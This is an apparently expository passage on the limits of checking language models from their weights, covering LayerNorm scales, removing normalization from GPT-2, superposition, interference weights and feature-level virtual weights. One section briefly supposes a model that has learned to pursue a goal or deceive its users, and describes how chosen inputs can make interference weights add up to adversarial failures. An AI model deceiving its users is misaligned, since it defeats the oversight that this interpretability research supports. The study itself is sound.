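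In GPT-2 Medium, Baroni and colleagues identified three such neurons and replaced each neuron's activation with its average over the data. The entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, fell by more than 3 percent, while the loss changed by about 0.1 percent. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the token that comes next. The neurons therefore seem to adjust the model's confidence with little effect on how well it predicts. A reader who multiplied their output vectors by the unembedding matrix would not see this effect.

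### Before attention and MLP layers, the scale can change behaviour

Besides affecting confidence, the scale can change which token an attention head inside the network attends to most, because the head compares positions that each have their own scale. Suppose two earlier tokens would have attention scores of 6 and 4 if the model skipped normalization at their positions. If their scales are 3 and 1, dividing by them gives scores of 2 and 4, so the head attends mostly to the second token instead of the first. Normalization at the attending position divides all its scores by the same number, so it only sharpens or flattens the attention pattern.

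Tao and colleagues measured how much such a factor can matter. In models with 190 million parameters, they took the key vectors, which determine how strongly other positions attend to a token, and swapped their lengths between texts while keeping their directions. In a model with standard attention, this raised the loss by 0.188. The experiment changed the keys' lengths, not the normalization scale, but both multiply the attention score by a factor for each token.

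In an MLP layer with ReLU units and no biases, dividing all the inputs by a positive number divides the output by the same number and doesn't change which gates are open. With a bias, the scale can affect whether a gate opens. If a unit's weighted sum is 3 before normalization and its bias is −1, dividing the sum by 2 gives a pre-activation of 0.5 and the gate opens, but dividing it by 4 gives −0.25 and the gate stays closed. With GELU or SiLU, the scale matters even without a bias, because the fraction of a pre-activation that passes through depends on its size.

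Tao and colleagues note that some recent models, including OLMo 3 and Qwen 3, also use QK-Norm, which normalizes a head's queries and keys (the vectors it obtains from W_Q and W_K) before comparing them. QK-Norm is meant to stop attention scores from growing out of control during training. A weight-based check then has two more scales to account for in each score, one for the query and one for the key. Elhage and colleagues read a table of which tokens attend to which others from the weights of their small models. In a model with QK-Norm, such a table would need correcting for both scales.

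### Freezing the scale

The usual workaround is to run the model on a text, record the scale at each normalization, and treat the recorded numbers as constants. Each normalization is then a fixed linear map, and researchers can again multiply matrices along a path through the residual stream. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, names several interpretability studies that freeze the scales this way. Attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another on a single prompt, also use this method.

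The resulting coefficients apply only to the text on which the scales were recorded. A virtual weight of 6 between two units gives an effect of 3 per unit of activation on a token where the scale is 2, and 1.5 where the scale is 4. The method reproduces the model's output exactly on the recorded text, but the test no longer relies on the weights alone because the scales come from data.

Freezing the scale also gives wrong answers about changes to the same text. In the example with (3, 4), the head that added (0, 4) lowers the normalized first entry from 1.41 to 0.85, but a reader who kept the scale at 3.54 would conclude that the head has no effect on that entry.

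Using a single average scale for all texts instead can ruin a model, even though, as Heimersheim notes, the scale varies little between most tokens. When he replaced every scale in GPT-2 Small with a constant at once, the model broke beyond repair, and its loss stayed far above 20 or became NaN (not a number). Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens would give a loss of about 10.8.

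The exceptions probably matter a great deal. In GPT-2 Medium, Baroni and colleagues found that the vector at the first position grows to a length of about 3,600, close to ten times the length at other positions. Dividing it by the average scale leaves it far too long for the layers that take it as input. Zhu and colleagues describe a similar pattern in vision and speech models. About 99 percent of the values that enter a LayerNorm lie in a range where its effect is nearly linear, but a fixed linear map cannot reproduce its effect on the extreme values outside that range.

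### Direct logit attribution and its error

Direct logit attribution is a common way of dividing a model's prediction among its components. It takes the vector c that a component adds to the residual stream, divides it by the frozen final scale, and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix. This is meant to estimate the component's direct effect, which is how much the logits change when we subtract c from the final residual stream and normalize again with the new scale.

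Baroni and colleagues compared the two for every attention head in GPT-2 Small, using the logit of the correct next token on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. The average error was 49 percent of the average size of the direct effect, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 30 to 66 percent.

The error is large even though removing one head can change the scale only slightly, because a change in scale affects the whole logit and not just the head's share. Suppose the rest of the stream contributes 20 to a logit and the head contributes 0.4 by direct attribution. If removing the head lowers the scale by 1 percent, the remaining 20 rises to about 20.2. The head's true direct effect is therefore about 0.2, half of what direct attribution gives. Some of this error may be harmless, because any part that is equal for all tokens doesn't affect the probabilities.

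### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

Heimersheim showed that a trained model can learn to work without LayerNorm if the normalizations are removed one at a time. He replaced the scale with a constant in one layer, trained the model for a few more steps, and moved on to the next. He gave the first position and the end-of-text token their own constants, then removed these near the end. After about 500 million tokens of further training, GPT-2 Small had no LayerNorm left. Its loss on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, was 3.000, compared with 2.966 for a model that had received equivalent training with LayerNorm.

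Baroni and colleagues extended this to the whole GPT-2 family, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. For the constant, they used the average standard deviation over all tokens in a batch, fixed when they made each replacement. They split the normalization before each attention layer in two, one for the queries and keys and one for the values, the vectors that a head carries to other positions. They replaced the MLP normalizations first, layer by layer, then those for queries and keys, then those for values, and finally the one before the unembedding. Counted this way, GPT-2 Small has 37 normalizations and GPT-2 XL has 145. In GPT-2 XL, they made the replacements between steps 50 and 722 of an 800-step run, with about half a million tokens per step.

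They also added an auxiliary loss that penalizes the squared difference between each token's standard deviation at the final normalization and an average over ordinary tokens. This trains the model to keep its vectors at similar lengths, so that one constant works for all of them. An earlier version of the procedure without the penalty succeeded on GPT-2 Small but failed on larger models.

As a control, they gave each model the same further training with LayerNorm in place. The table shows the resulting losses on OpenWebText. Its last two columns cover the Pile, a diverse text collection, and show how much higher the loss was for the model without LayerNorm than for the best model with it. The filtered version of the Pile omits sequences with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText.

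| Model | OpenWebText, with LayerNorm | OpenWebText, without | Difference | Difference on the filtered Pile | Difference on the full Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 | 0.086 | 0.040 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 | 0.096 | 0.142 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 | 0.081 | 0.218 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 | 0.025 | about 128 |

A difference of 0.025 means that the model gives the correct token about 2.5 percent less probability on average (geometric mean). Apart from GPT-2 XL on the full Pile, the differences are small, and on OpenWebText they do not grow with model size. Longer training did not close the gap, which suggests that LayerNorm gives a small but lasting benefit.

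### What changed inside the edited models

In the edited GPT-2 Small, the error of direct logit attribution fell to exactly 0 percent, because without a variable scale the attribution and the direct effect are the same formula. A reader can use the weights to compute the direct effect of any vector in the residual stream on any logit, for every input.

Removing LayerNorm did not make attribution patching more accurate. This method uses the gradient to estimate the effect of replacing an activation from one prompt with the corresponding activation from another, without running each replacement. Researchers had suspected LayerNorm of causing the method's errors, because the gradient vanishes along the residual stream's own direction. Baroni and colleagues tested this on 480 prompts, with replacements in the residual stream before each block, and found that the errors were about as large without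 LayerNorm as with it. They attribute the remaining errors to the transformer's other nonlinear parts. The edited model still has activation functions and attention, so the coefficients of longer paths through it still vary with the input.

Confidence neurons stopped working. The same three neurons in GPT-2 Medium kept their large output weights, but replacing their activations with averages no longer changed the loss or the entropy at all. This is good evidence that they had worked through the scale. (GPT-2 XL did not fit the pattern of the smaller models on this point, even before the editing.)

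The edited models were also more confident than they should be. In GPT-2 Medium, the entropy of the predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the calibration error, the average gap between the model's confidence and how often it is right, rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. In GPT-2 XL, the calibration error rose only from 0.022 to 0.025. Disabling the confidence neurons does not seem to explain all of this. When Baroni and colleagues disabled three of them in a GPT-2 Small that still had LayerNorm, its entropy matched that of the edited model, but its loss still differed by about 0.06.

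The first position's vector also became shorter in the edited GPT-2 Medium. Its length had previously reached 3,600 but now stayed between about 300 and 500. The share of heads that put at least 30 percent of their attention on the first token fell from 55 to 45 percent.

### Three sequences that break GPT-2 XL

On the full Pile, the edited GPT-2 XL has a mean loss of 130.2, compared with 2.4 for the original. Its median loss is 1.09, close to the original's 1.01. Baroni and colleagues traced the high mean to three of 10,000 sequences, which contained characters such as tabs and form feeds in combinations absent from the training text. In each of the three, the loss jumped partway through and stayed high, reaching up to 5 million on single tokens.

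The original model could not produce such numbers, because a vector that has passed through RMSNorm, or through LayerNorm before its gain and bias, is never longer than √d, which is 40 in GPT-2 XL. The weights therefore limit how large any logit can be, whatever the input. If a constant replaces the scale, the logits grow in proportion to the length of the residual vector, which the architecture does not limit. The limit that normalization provides is easy to calculate from the weights, even though normalization makes individual effects harder to read from them.

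Kanavalau and colleagues removed the normalizations from GPT-2 XL by a different method and did not see this failure. They blended each normalized vector with the unnormalized vector multiplied by a fixed factor, and gradually shifted the blend toward the latter in all layers at once. Their penalty keeps vectors near a fixed target length, whereas the penalty Baroni and colleagues used relied on an average that changed from batch to batch. The resulting model had a loss of 2.65 on the full Pile. So removing LayerNorm does not inevitably cause the extreme losses, although a good average on the Pile does not rule out other texts that would trigger them.

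### Newer architectures and other replacements

Kanavalau and colleagues also trained small models from scratch with RMSNorm and SwiGLU, the combination used in Llama and Qwen, and removed the normalizations during training. For models with 1 to 30 million parameters trained on simple children's stories, removing all but the final normalization raised the loss by 0.7 to 1.5 percent. Training was less stable when they also removed the final one. Without it, a model that already predicts the right token can lower its loss further just by making its logits larger, and the logits grew rapidly unless the penalty on length limited their growth.

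These models are tiny, and Kanavalau and colleagues caution that their results do not establish that the method works for pretraining at a billion parameters. They also leave open how extreme activations and unfamiliar text affect the edited models. No one seems to have published a result on removing normalization from a pretrained model of the Llama or Qwen class.

The best evidence that large models can do without normalization comes from Dynamic Tanh, which Zhu and colleagues propose as a substitute. It replaces the division with tanh(αx), applied to each entry separately, where α is a single learned number per layer. A gain and a bias follow, as in LayerNorm. They trained LLaMA models with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, and the final losses were within 0.01 of those with RMSNorm.

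Dynamic Tanh would fix the problem in the (3, 4) example. With α = 0.5, the first entry becomes 0.91 whether or not the head adds its 4 to the second. But tanh flattens out for large values, so adding 1 to an entry raises the result by 0.46 if the entry was 0 and by 0.06 if it was 3. Each entry of the residual stream is a sum of contributions from many layers and features, so these contributions still change one another's effects. Baroni and colleagues similarly object that Dynamic Tanh remains a nonlinear function whose role nobody understands.

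A linear replacement would make the weights easier to read, but a network may be hard to train with one from the start. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) tested many functions in place of LayerNorm in an image classifier. A plain linear function failed to train, while one that cut off large values worked about as well as LayerNorm. The best function, a smooth curve similar to tanh, also matched LayerNorm in a language model the size of GPT-2 Small. Both had a loss of 2.94, compared with 2.97 for Dynamic Tanh, another replacement. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) argues that Dynamic Tanh has no explicit guarantee of stability in large training runs.

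A model labelled "normalization-free" may still use normalization. *Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training* (2026) applies the label to a 330-million-parameter model, modelled on Qwen 3, that has no RMSNorm layers with learned gains. The model still has an RMSNorm without gains after each attention block, as well as QK-Norm. Such a model is no easier to read, because the learned gains it lacks could already be folded into the weights.

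### Does removal show that normalization is no real obstacle?

These experiments are good evidence that language models at the scale of GPT-2 don't need normalization, and in that sense it is not a fundamental obstacle to a weight-based check. A useful network needs some nonlinear part, but activation functions and attention can supply it.

Removing normalization is less useful for checking a model that already exists. The edited GPT-2 has different weights, different confidence and a different treatment of the first token, so a claim about direct effects on the logits can be exact for the edited model but false for the original. Heimersheim says he does not know whether findings would transfer between the two. Finding out would require comparing them on text, and a weight-based check was meant to avoid depending on test data. The confidence neurons show how a comparison could mislead, since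 their weights look the same in both models but their effect exists in only one.

The problem would disappear if developers deployed the edited model itself. Heimersheim does not expect them to, because he considers even a 0.05 increase in loss significant for a modern language model. By his rough estimate, that is the difference in loss between GPT-2 Small and a model with a fifth fewer parameters.

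## How superposition puts unwanted connections into the weights

In a GPT-2 without LayerNorm, every vector in the residual stream has a fixed direct effect on the logits. The weights can still mislead a reader, because some arise from superposition and reflect nothing the model learned about its task. Superposition means that a model represents more features than its vectors have dimensions.

### Superposition and polysemantic neurons

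*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) assumes that each feature has a direction, and that an activation vector is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by how active the feature is. A space with m dimensions has room for at most m perpendicular directions. If a model represents more features than that, some directions must overlap, and a vector that contains one feature also appears to contain a little of others.

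A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. Superposition can cause this, but a neuron can also be polysemantic without it. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, with the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), so both neurons respond to both features. The two directions are perpendicular, so a reader who knows them can still recover each feature exactly with a dot product. The residual stream has no neurons, because no activation function acts on its entries individually, but it can still hold features in superposition.

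Finding the right directions is therefore enough to deal with polysemantic neurons, but it does not remove the overlap between features in superposition.

### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage and Hume's group studied superposition in a small model that compresses a list of features x into a shorter vector h = Wx and then tries to recover the list as

ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The columns of W are the feature directions. The matrix WᵀW holds the virtual weight from each input feature to each output feature, and each entry is the dot product of those two features' directions. Since the task is to copy each feature, the ideal WᵀW has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

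Suppose there are three features, A, B and C, and only two dimensions. The best one can do is to place three vectors of length 1 at angles of 120 degrees: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Each virtual weight from a feature to itself is 1, and each weight between two different features is −0.5. With no bias, the model gives these outputs:

| Active features | A, B, C before ReLU | A, B, C after ReLU |
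|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only A is active, the ReLU removes the two negative numbers and the output matches the input. When A and B are both active, each comes out at half its true value. When all three are active, their directions sum to zero and the output is the same as when none are active.

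The −0.5 appears only because two dimensions cannot hold three perpendicular directions. The features in this example are unrelated, but a reader who saw only the weights might wrongly conclude that the model had learned to treat A as evidence against B.

Training can still favour this arrangement if the features are rarely active. Suppose each feature independently has a 5 percent chance of being active with strength 1. If the model represents A and B perfectly and leaves out C, its average squared error is at least 0.0475, compared with about 0.004 if the three vectors are at 120 degrees. The second error is smaller because two features are seldom active together. Elhage and colleagues saw this effect when they trained their model on five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually active, the model represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest,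 but when they were inactive 90 percent of the time, it arranged all five as a pentagon. The same model without the ReLU never represented more features than dimensions, because it could not filter out the interference.

### A lower limit on the overlap

More dimensions make the overlaps smaller, and a result known as the Welch bound says how small they can get. Take n vectors of length 1 in m dimensions, with n larger than m, and put all their dot products in an n × n table. The diagonal entries are all 1, so the eigenvalues of the table sum to n. At most m of them are nonzero, and their squares therefore sum to at least n²/m. This is also the sum of the squares of all the entries in the table. The diagonal accounts for n of it, which leaves at least n²/m − n for the n(n − 1) entries off the diagonal. The average squared overlap is therefore at least

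(n − m) / (m(n − 1))

and the largest overlap is at least the square root of this number. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, use the bound to explain how larger models reduce interference. It gives the following values:

| Features | Dimensions | Smallest possible value of the largest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.20 |
| 4,096 | 256 | 0.06 |
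| 50,000 | 768 | 0.04 |

The last row has about as many features as GPT-2 has tokens in its vocabulary, and as many dimensions as GPT-2 Small has in its residual stream. As the number of features grows, the bound levels off at 1/√m. The largest overlap can exceed the bound, and must do so once there are more than m(m + 1)/2 features.

Liu and colleagues also measured the overlaps between the rows of the unembedding matrix, one per token, in the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia families. The average squared overlap was roughly 1/m in models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. This shows that the token directions are crowded, but it doesn't show that training arranged them in any special way, because random vectors have the same average.

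Even when each overlap is only 0.06, the contributions of several active features add up. *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) approximates the total that a feature receives from the others as random noise. The variance of this noise is the number of active features, times their mean squared activation, times the average squared overlap. With 4,096 features in 256 dimensions and 50 of them active at strength 1, the typical noise is about 0.43, compared with a signal of 1. A negative bias before the ReLU can filter out much of the noise, but it also weakens the signal.

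Widening a model reduces the problem only slowly. In a version of the toy model with 10,000 equally common features, about 50 of them active at a time, Guo and colleagues found that narrow models left many features out entirely. Wider models represented more features, and always more than they had dimensions. The error began to fall in proportion to 1/m only once the model represented every feature.

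### Why the correct features are not enough

Even if someone finds all the feature directions without error, the weights between the features still include unwanted connections. In the example with three features, a later unit that should respond only to A needs an input weight vector whose dot product with both B and C is zero. But B and C together span the whole plane, so the only such vector is (0, 0), and a unit with those weights doesn't respond to A either.

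If two layers both hold their features in superposition, the connections between those features are also in superposition, because they have to pass through too few dimensions. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls this weight superposition. For example, 100 features have 10,000 possible connections to 100 others. If the connections pass through 20 dimensions, the matrices on either side hold 2,000 numbers each, so the network cannot set all 10,000 connections independently. Getting the important ones right leaves unwanted values in others.

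The network uses these unwanted values, called interference weights, in its computation, but they do not help it and often make its loss worse. Olah and colleagues suspect they may be the main obstacle to explaining a whole model from its weights. Avoiding them was also a major reason for developing attribution graphs, which explain one prompt at a time.

Their study is an informal note. They ask readers to treat it like preliminary experiments a colleague presents at a lab meeting, and say they have low confidence in all its claims.

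### Interference weights in two toy models

The first experiment uses the copying model with 100 features in 20 dimensions, each active 2 percent of the time. Ideally, the model would have 100 nonzero virtual weights, one from each feature to itself, and the other 9,900 would be zero. Olah and colleagues had first suspected interference when they saw the weights of a one-layer transformer, and they stopped training the copying model early because the result then looked more like those weights.

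They trained the model twice, with different random starting weights and data, and plotted each virtual weight in one model against the same weight in the other. The real weights were clearly positive in both. The interference weights were unrelated, so a connection that was positive in one model was as likely to be negative as positive in the other. When they trained the models to convergence, the real weights agreed perfectly, while the interference weights became more regular but still disagreed.

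This pattern makes sense if interference depends on how each model happens to arrange its features. It also suggests a test, because a connection that reappears in a second training run is probably one the task needs. The test requires a second model, and for language models you would also have to match the two models' features first.

If real weights were always large and interference weights always small, a reader could just ignore the small ones. In the one-layer transformer, however, a feature for base64 text (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits) had real and interference weights of similar size. The copying model did not reproduce this well, so Olah and colleagues built a second model with a harder task. It has to compute

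ReLU(Ax + v)

where A is a fixed random matrix and every entry of v is −0.1. The model first multiplies x by one matrix to compress it, then uses a separate matrix to produce the output. In the version they plot, 128 features pass through 16 dimensions. A consists of eight blocks along its diagonal, and a tenth of the entries in each block are nonzero, with values between 0 and 1. The task therefore calls for about 205 connections out of 16,384.

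In this model, the sizes of real and interference weights overlapped strongly, so a threshold high enough to exclude most interference would also discard real connections. However, Olah and colleagues had difficulty finding settings that produced both this overlap and an informative comparison between two training runs, and they found none in which both persisted to convergence. The overlap may therefore depend partly on incomplete training. Large language models may not be trained to convergence in this sense either, so we cannot infer from the toy model how strong the overlap is in them.

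### Two definitions that can disagree

Separating real weights from interference requires a definition of interference. One definition uses an ideal weight, the value a virtual weight would take if the features did not have to share dimensions and training could set each connection freely. Interference is the difference between the observed value and this ideal. The other definition uses the loss. A virtual weight is real if setting it alone to zero raises the loss, and it is interference if the loss falls or stays the same.

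Both definitions count all of the −0.5 between A and B as interference. The ideal weight is zero, and removing the −0.5 changes nothing when only one feature is active and improves the output when both are.

The two definitions can differ in other cases. If the ideal weight is 1 and the model has 0.6, the interference is −0.4 under the first definition, but the whole weight is real under the second. Suppose instead that two features that often occur together have weights of 0.3 and −0.3 to an unrelated third feature. The ideal value of both weights is zero, so both are interference under the first definition. But removing the −0.3 leaves nothing to cancel the 0.3, so the loss rises and the −0.3 is real under the second definition.

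Both definitions also take too much computation to apply to every weight in a large model. Two layers with 10 million features each have 10¹⁴ possible connections between them. The first definition would require training all of them, and the second would require measuring the loss again for each one. Olah and colleagues worry that a full description may eventually need billions of features.

They therefore used the toy model to try four scores that take less compute. The scores were the weight's size, its average effect on its target, a variant of that average that favours effects on strongly active targets, and how often the weight has any effect. As ground truth, they called a weight real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. They first measured what share of the real weights each score found and how many false ones it included.

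Finding every real weight may be the wrong goal, though, because some matter far more than others. The results were much more promising when they instead measured the selected weights' share of the total effect on the loss. But this total is the sum of the effects of removing each weight separately. Removing thousands at once could have a different effect, because the contributions of several weights interact in the ReLU.

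A more ambitious approach would try to reconstruct the full set of ideal weights from the compressed ones. Mathematicians can recover a long list of numbers from a short one if most numbers in the long list are zero and the short list is a linear function of the long one. Olah and colleagues give an example in which the compressed weights aren't a linear function of the ideal ones. Two features that are never negative share one dimension, A as +1 and B as −1, and the network has to double both. A single weight of 2 doubles either feature. If the compressed weight were the sum of the two ideal weights, it would be 4. In this example it is more like the maximum of the two, and in less tidy arrangements features only partly share a weight.

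### Can a safety analysis ignore interference?

Olah and colleagues think alignment researchers can probably ignore interference weights, or at least that these weights matter much less than real ones. Training strengthens connections that lower the loss, and interference weights do not lower it. So if a model has learned to pursue a goal or to deceive its users, one would expect the connections behind that behaviour to be real weights. They add that they are not fully convinced and that the claim needs serious scrutiny. The claim matters because an analysis of a whole model may be possible only if researchers can ignore interference.

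Interference weights affect what the model does whether or not training favoured them. Normally their contributions are small and partly cancel, but someone who chooses the input can make them add up. Suppose a feature overlaps with 100 others by 0.06 each, with random signs, and each of those is active at 0.1. The total contribution then has a typical size of 0.06. If an attacker instead picks 100 features whose overlaps are all +0.06, the total is 0.6, which could be enough to switch the feature on.

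Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that this mechanism helps explain adversarial examples, inputs with tiny changes that make a network fail. They trained 30 models to copy 100 features using 20 dimensions and varied how often the features were active. Rarer features led to more superposition, and models with more superposition were generally easier to attack, although vulnerability dropped when models arranged their features in opposite pairs. When they trained models on attacked inputs to make them robust, the models represented fewer features, and those features overlapped about half as much on average as the features in ordinary models.

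The evidence from a realistic network is less direct. Gorton and Lewis compared versions of the image classifier ResNet18 that differed in robustness, using sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a vector of activations from a small number of learned features. The autoencoders worked better on the more robust classifiers, as expected if those had less superposition. Adversarial images also activated more features than clean ones. In the last stage, a strong attack raised the average number from 126 to 351, though a weaker one barely changed it.

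This is good evidence that superposition contributes to adversarial examples in toy models. In ResNet18, nobody can yet change the amount of superposition directly and measure the effect on robustness, so Gorton and Lewis can't say how much superposition contributes or rule out other causes.

Even so, the objection is serious for a weight-based check, whose main attraction is that it covers inputs nobody has tried. A check that leaves out the interference weights describes the model only on inputs where their total effect stays small. Treating them as a worst-case error does not help much either. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, if half of the other features overlap with a given one by 0.2, activating them all would add about 10 to a feature whose own full signal is 1. Ruling out such inputs requires information from the data about which features can be active together. Ignoring interference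 is easier to defend if the question is what a model tends to do on ordinary inputs.

### When the overlap helps

The case for ignoring interference depends on it being noise. In Olah and colleagues' toy models, this is largely true by design, because the features are mostly independent. Olah and colleagues also tried a model with two groups of 100 features, where features from different groups never occur together. The weights between the groups varied more than those within a group, and some were very large and negative. So the pattern of overlap can depend on the data even when the weights serve no purpose.

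Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, show that with realistic data the overlap can also be useful. They trained a copying model on passages from Wikipedia. Each of its 10,000 features records whether a certain word occurs in a passage. The model reconstructs feature i as

ReLU(|w_i|² f_i + sum over j ≠ i of (w_i · w_j) f_j + b_i)

The first term is the signal from the feature itself, and the sum is the interference from all the others. If the features are unrelated, the sum carries no information about feature i. But "December" and "Christmas" often occur in the same passage. The model gave them overlapping directions, so the presence of "December" helps it reconstruct "Christmas". When a passage mentions all twelve months, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel, and the model does not wrongly reconstruct "Christmas".

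For some words, the interference carries most of the information. The model could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only word in a passage. In 81 percent of the passages that contained "Beatles", the model reconstructed the word better with the surrounding words present than from "Beatles" alone. The ReLU and a negative bias kept the model from reporting "Beatles" when similar words appeared without it.

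A weight like the one from "December" to "Christmas" is interference under one of the two definitions and real under the other. With enough dimensions, the model could copy each word perfectly from its own input, so the ideal weight between the two words is zero and the observed weight is all interference. But removing the weight from the compressed model would make the reconstruction worse, so the weight is real when judged by its effect on the loss. It would probably also count as real in a comparison of two training runs, since both models would learn from the same word statistics.

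A weight's effect on the loss is the better guide for explaining the model as it is. By that standard, a weight that superposition produced is not an interference weight if it improves the output. Discarding every connection that an ideal model would lack is therefore riskier. The weights are also harder to read, because the same weight can help on passages where two words occur together and do harm on others.

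Ordinary, harmful overlap still occurs alongside this helpful kind. Prieto and colleagues tested which words a linear function could recover from the compressed vector in a model with 800 dimensions. It recovered the 522 most frequent words, but another 4,073 required a nonlinear function, which has to filter out harmful interference. Their model only copies its input, and they have no general theory of when overlap helps and when it has to be filtered out.

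### Could a network do without superposition?

A network could in principle avoid superposition by giving each feature its own neuron, but it would need far more neurons. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, calculate how many neurons superposition can save. They consider networks that compute M features at once, such as the logical AND of M different pairs of inputs. Without superposition, this takes about M neurons.

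Counting the tasks a network can perform gives a lower limit on its size. Suppose an architecture can perform any of K tasks depending on its parameters. Each task needs its own parameter setting, so the parameters must hold at least log₂ K bits. For example, three features can be rearranged in six ways, so a network that can learn any of them needs at least log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits. M features have M! rearrangements, which require on the order of M log M bits. The same limit holds for the AND task, even if the network makes mistakes on some inputs. If the layers use square matrices with a fixed number of bits per parameter, the network needs at least on the order of √(M log M) neurons. Equivalently, n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features.

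Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to this limit, using on the order of √M log M neurons. For a million features, ignoring constant factors, the lower limit is about 4,500 neurons and the construction uses about 20,000. A network without superposition would need a million. Storing features without computing them takes even fewer dimensions, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. A residual stream could therefore hold many more features than any one layer can compute.

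The lower limit on parameters applies to networks with and without superposition. A dedicated neuron needs only two nonzero weights and a bias to compute the AND of two inputs. Recording which two inputs connect to each of M neurons takes on the order of M log M bits, the same as the lower limit. Superposition therefore saves neurons, but a network without it need not store more information if it can skip the zero weights. Such a network does, however, have to compute with a much wider layer in which most weights are zero. Superposition also helps a model of a given width reach a lower loss in training. Liu and colleagues reduced superposition in their toy models by changing how strongly training penalized large weights, but the models with less superposition had a higher loss.

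The constructed networks also show that a model with overlapping codes can still compute without error. Steps after each layer remove the interference before it builds up, so the output is exact as long as no more than two inputs are active. The network's size grows exponentially with the number of active inputs allowed. These are logical functions with very few active inputs, and Adler and Shavit acknowledge that their results do not capture the continuous quantities that real models compute.

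### Reading codes from superposed weights

If superposition is too useful to give up, we have to find a way to read the weights despite it. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) did this for several small networks, using only the weights and biases. They largely ignored the exact values and looked at whether each weight was positive, negative or near zero.

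The method relies on a pattern from the earlier construction. To compute the AND of inputs x3 and x6, the network connects both inputs to the same set of neurons, say neurons 4 and 10, with weights of 1, and gives each neuron a bias of −1. Each of these neurons then computes ReLU(x3 + x6 − 1), which is 1 only when both inputs are on. This set of neurons is the code for this AND. Other ANDs have their own codes, which may share a neuron with this one.

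Suppose neuron 4 also belongs to the code for x2 AND x4. If x2 and x3 are on, neuron 4 has an output of 1, although neither AND is true. But neuron 10 stays at 0, so the average over the code for x3 AND x6 is only 0.5, which a later threshold can reject. With longer codes, one shared neuron changes the average even less.

A reader can use the same redundancy. The weights at neuron 4 alone don't show which of its four inputs belong together. But x3 and x6 also have matching weights at neuron 10, while x2 and x3 do not. Comparing weights across neurons therefore identifies a real connection that the size of a single weight would not reveal.

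Networks trained in the usual way developed such codes without anyone building them in. Adler and colleagues extracted the codes and the whole computation from the weights for formulas that join several ANDs with OR and contain no negations. They did the same for a simplified, one-dimensional vision task. They also found the codes in networks trained on formulas with negations, but did not extract everything. As the formulas grew more complex, the codes no longer all fit, and the networks' accuracy broke down.

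This is a counterexample to the idea that superposition makes weights unreadable, but it covers only a narrow range of networks. Most of the evidence comes from networks with one hidden layer that compute logical formulas. Their inputs are also separate variables with known meanings, whereas a layer deep inside a language model receives features that are already in superposition. Adler and colleagues propose to reach such layers by decoding one layer at a time, starting at the input. So far they have preliminary results for networks with one hidden layer plus either an embedding layer or several outputs.

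## Finding interference weights in trained language models

In a toy model, the researcher chooses the task and therefore knows which connections it requires, so the remaining virtual weights must be interference. Nobody has a list of the connections a language model needs, so researchers have to work out from other evidence which of its virtual weights matter.

### Large weights between features that are never active together

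Ameisen and colleagues examined the virtual weights of an 18-layer research model and of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's commercial model. Their features came from a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. To get the virtual weight from one feature to another, they summed the first feature's output vectors for the layers in between and took the dot product with the second feature's input vector.

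One feature of the 18-layer model makes the model more likely to name a game. Many of this feature's largest virtual weights connect it to features with no clear relation to games. All the features share one residual stream, so every pair has a virtual weight, even if no text ever activates both features. The weight between two such features can be large without affecting what the model does on ordinary text.

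To see how common this is, they took 1,000 features that respond to addition problems and checked all their connections on about 150 million tokens. Among the smallest weights, often fewer than 10 percent joined features that were ever active together. Even among positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion went unused. Unused negative weights are harder to classify, because a strong negative weight can prevent its target from being active at the same time as its source.

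### Weighting connections by how often they are used

Ameisen and colleagues tried to filter out interference by multiplying each virtual weight by a statistic of how the two features behave on real text. Let V be the weight from feature i to feature j, and let a_i and a_j be their activations. The expected residual attribution (ERA) is

ERA = V × E[a_i × 1(a_j > 0)]

where E is the average over all tokens in a dataset and 1(a_j > 0) equals 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. ERA is the average strength of the direct connection, counting only tokens where the target is active. The target-weighted version (TWERA) is

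TWERA = V × E[a_i × a_j] / E[a_j]

It gives more weight to tokens on which the target is strongly active, because weak activations often have no single clear meaning.

An invented example shows how both scores behave. Suppose the target is active on 2 percent of tokens, always with strength 1, and receives connections from four sources:

| Source | Virtual weight | When the source is active | ERA | TWERA |
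|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | never together with the target | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | with strength 2, on half of the target's tokens | 0.01 | 0.5 |
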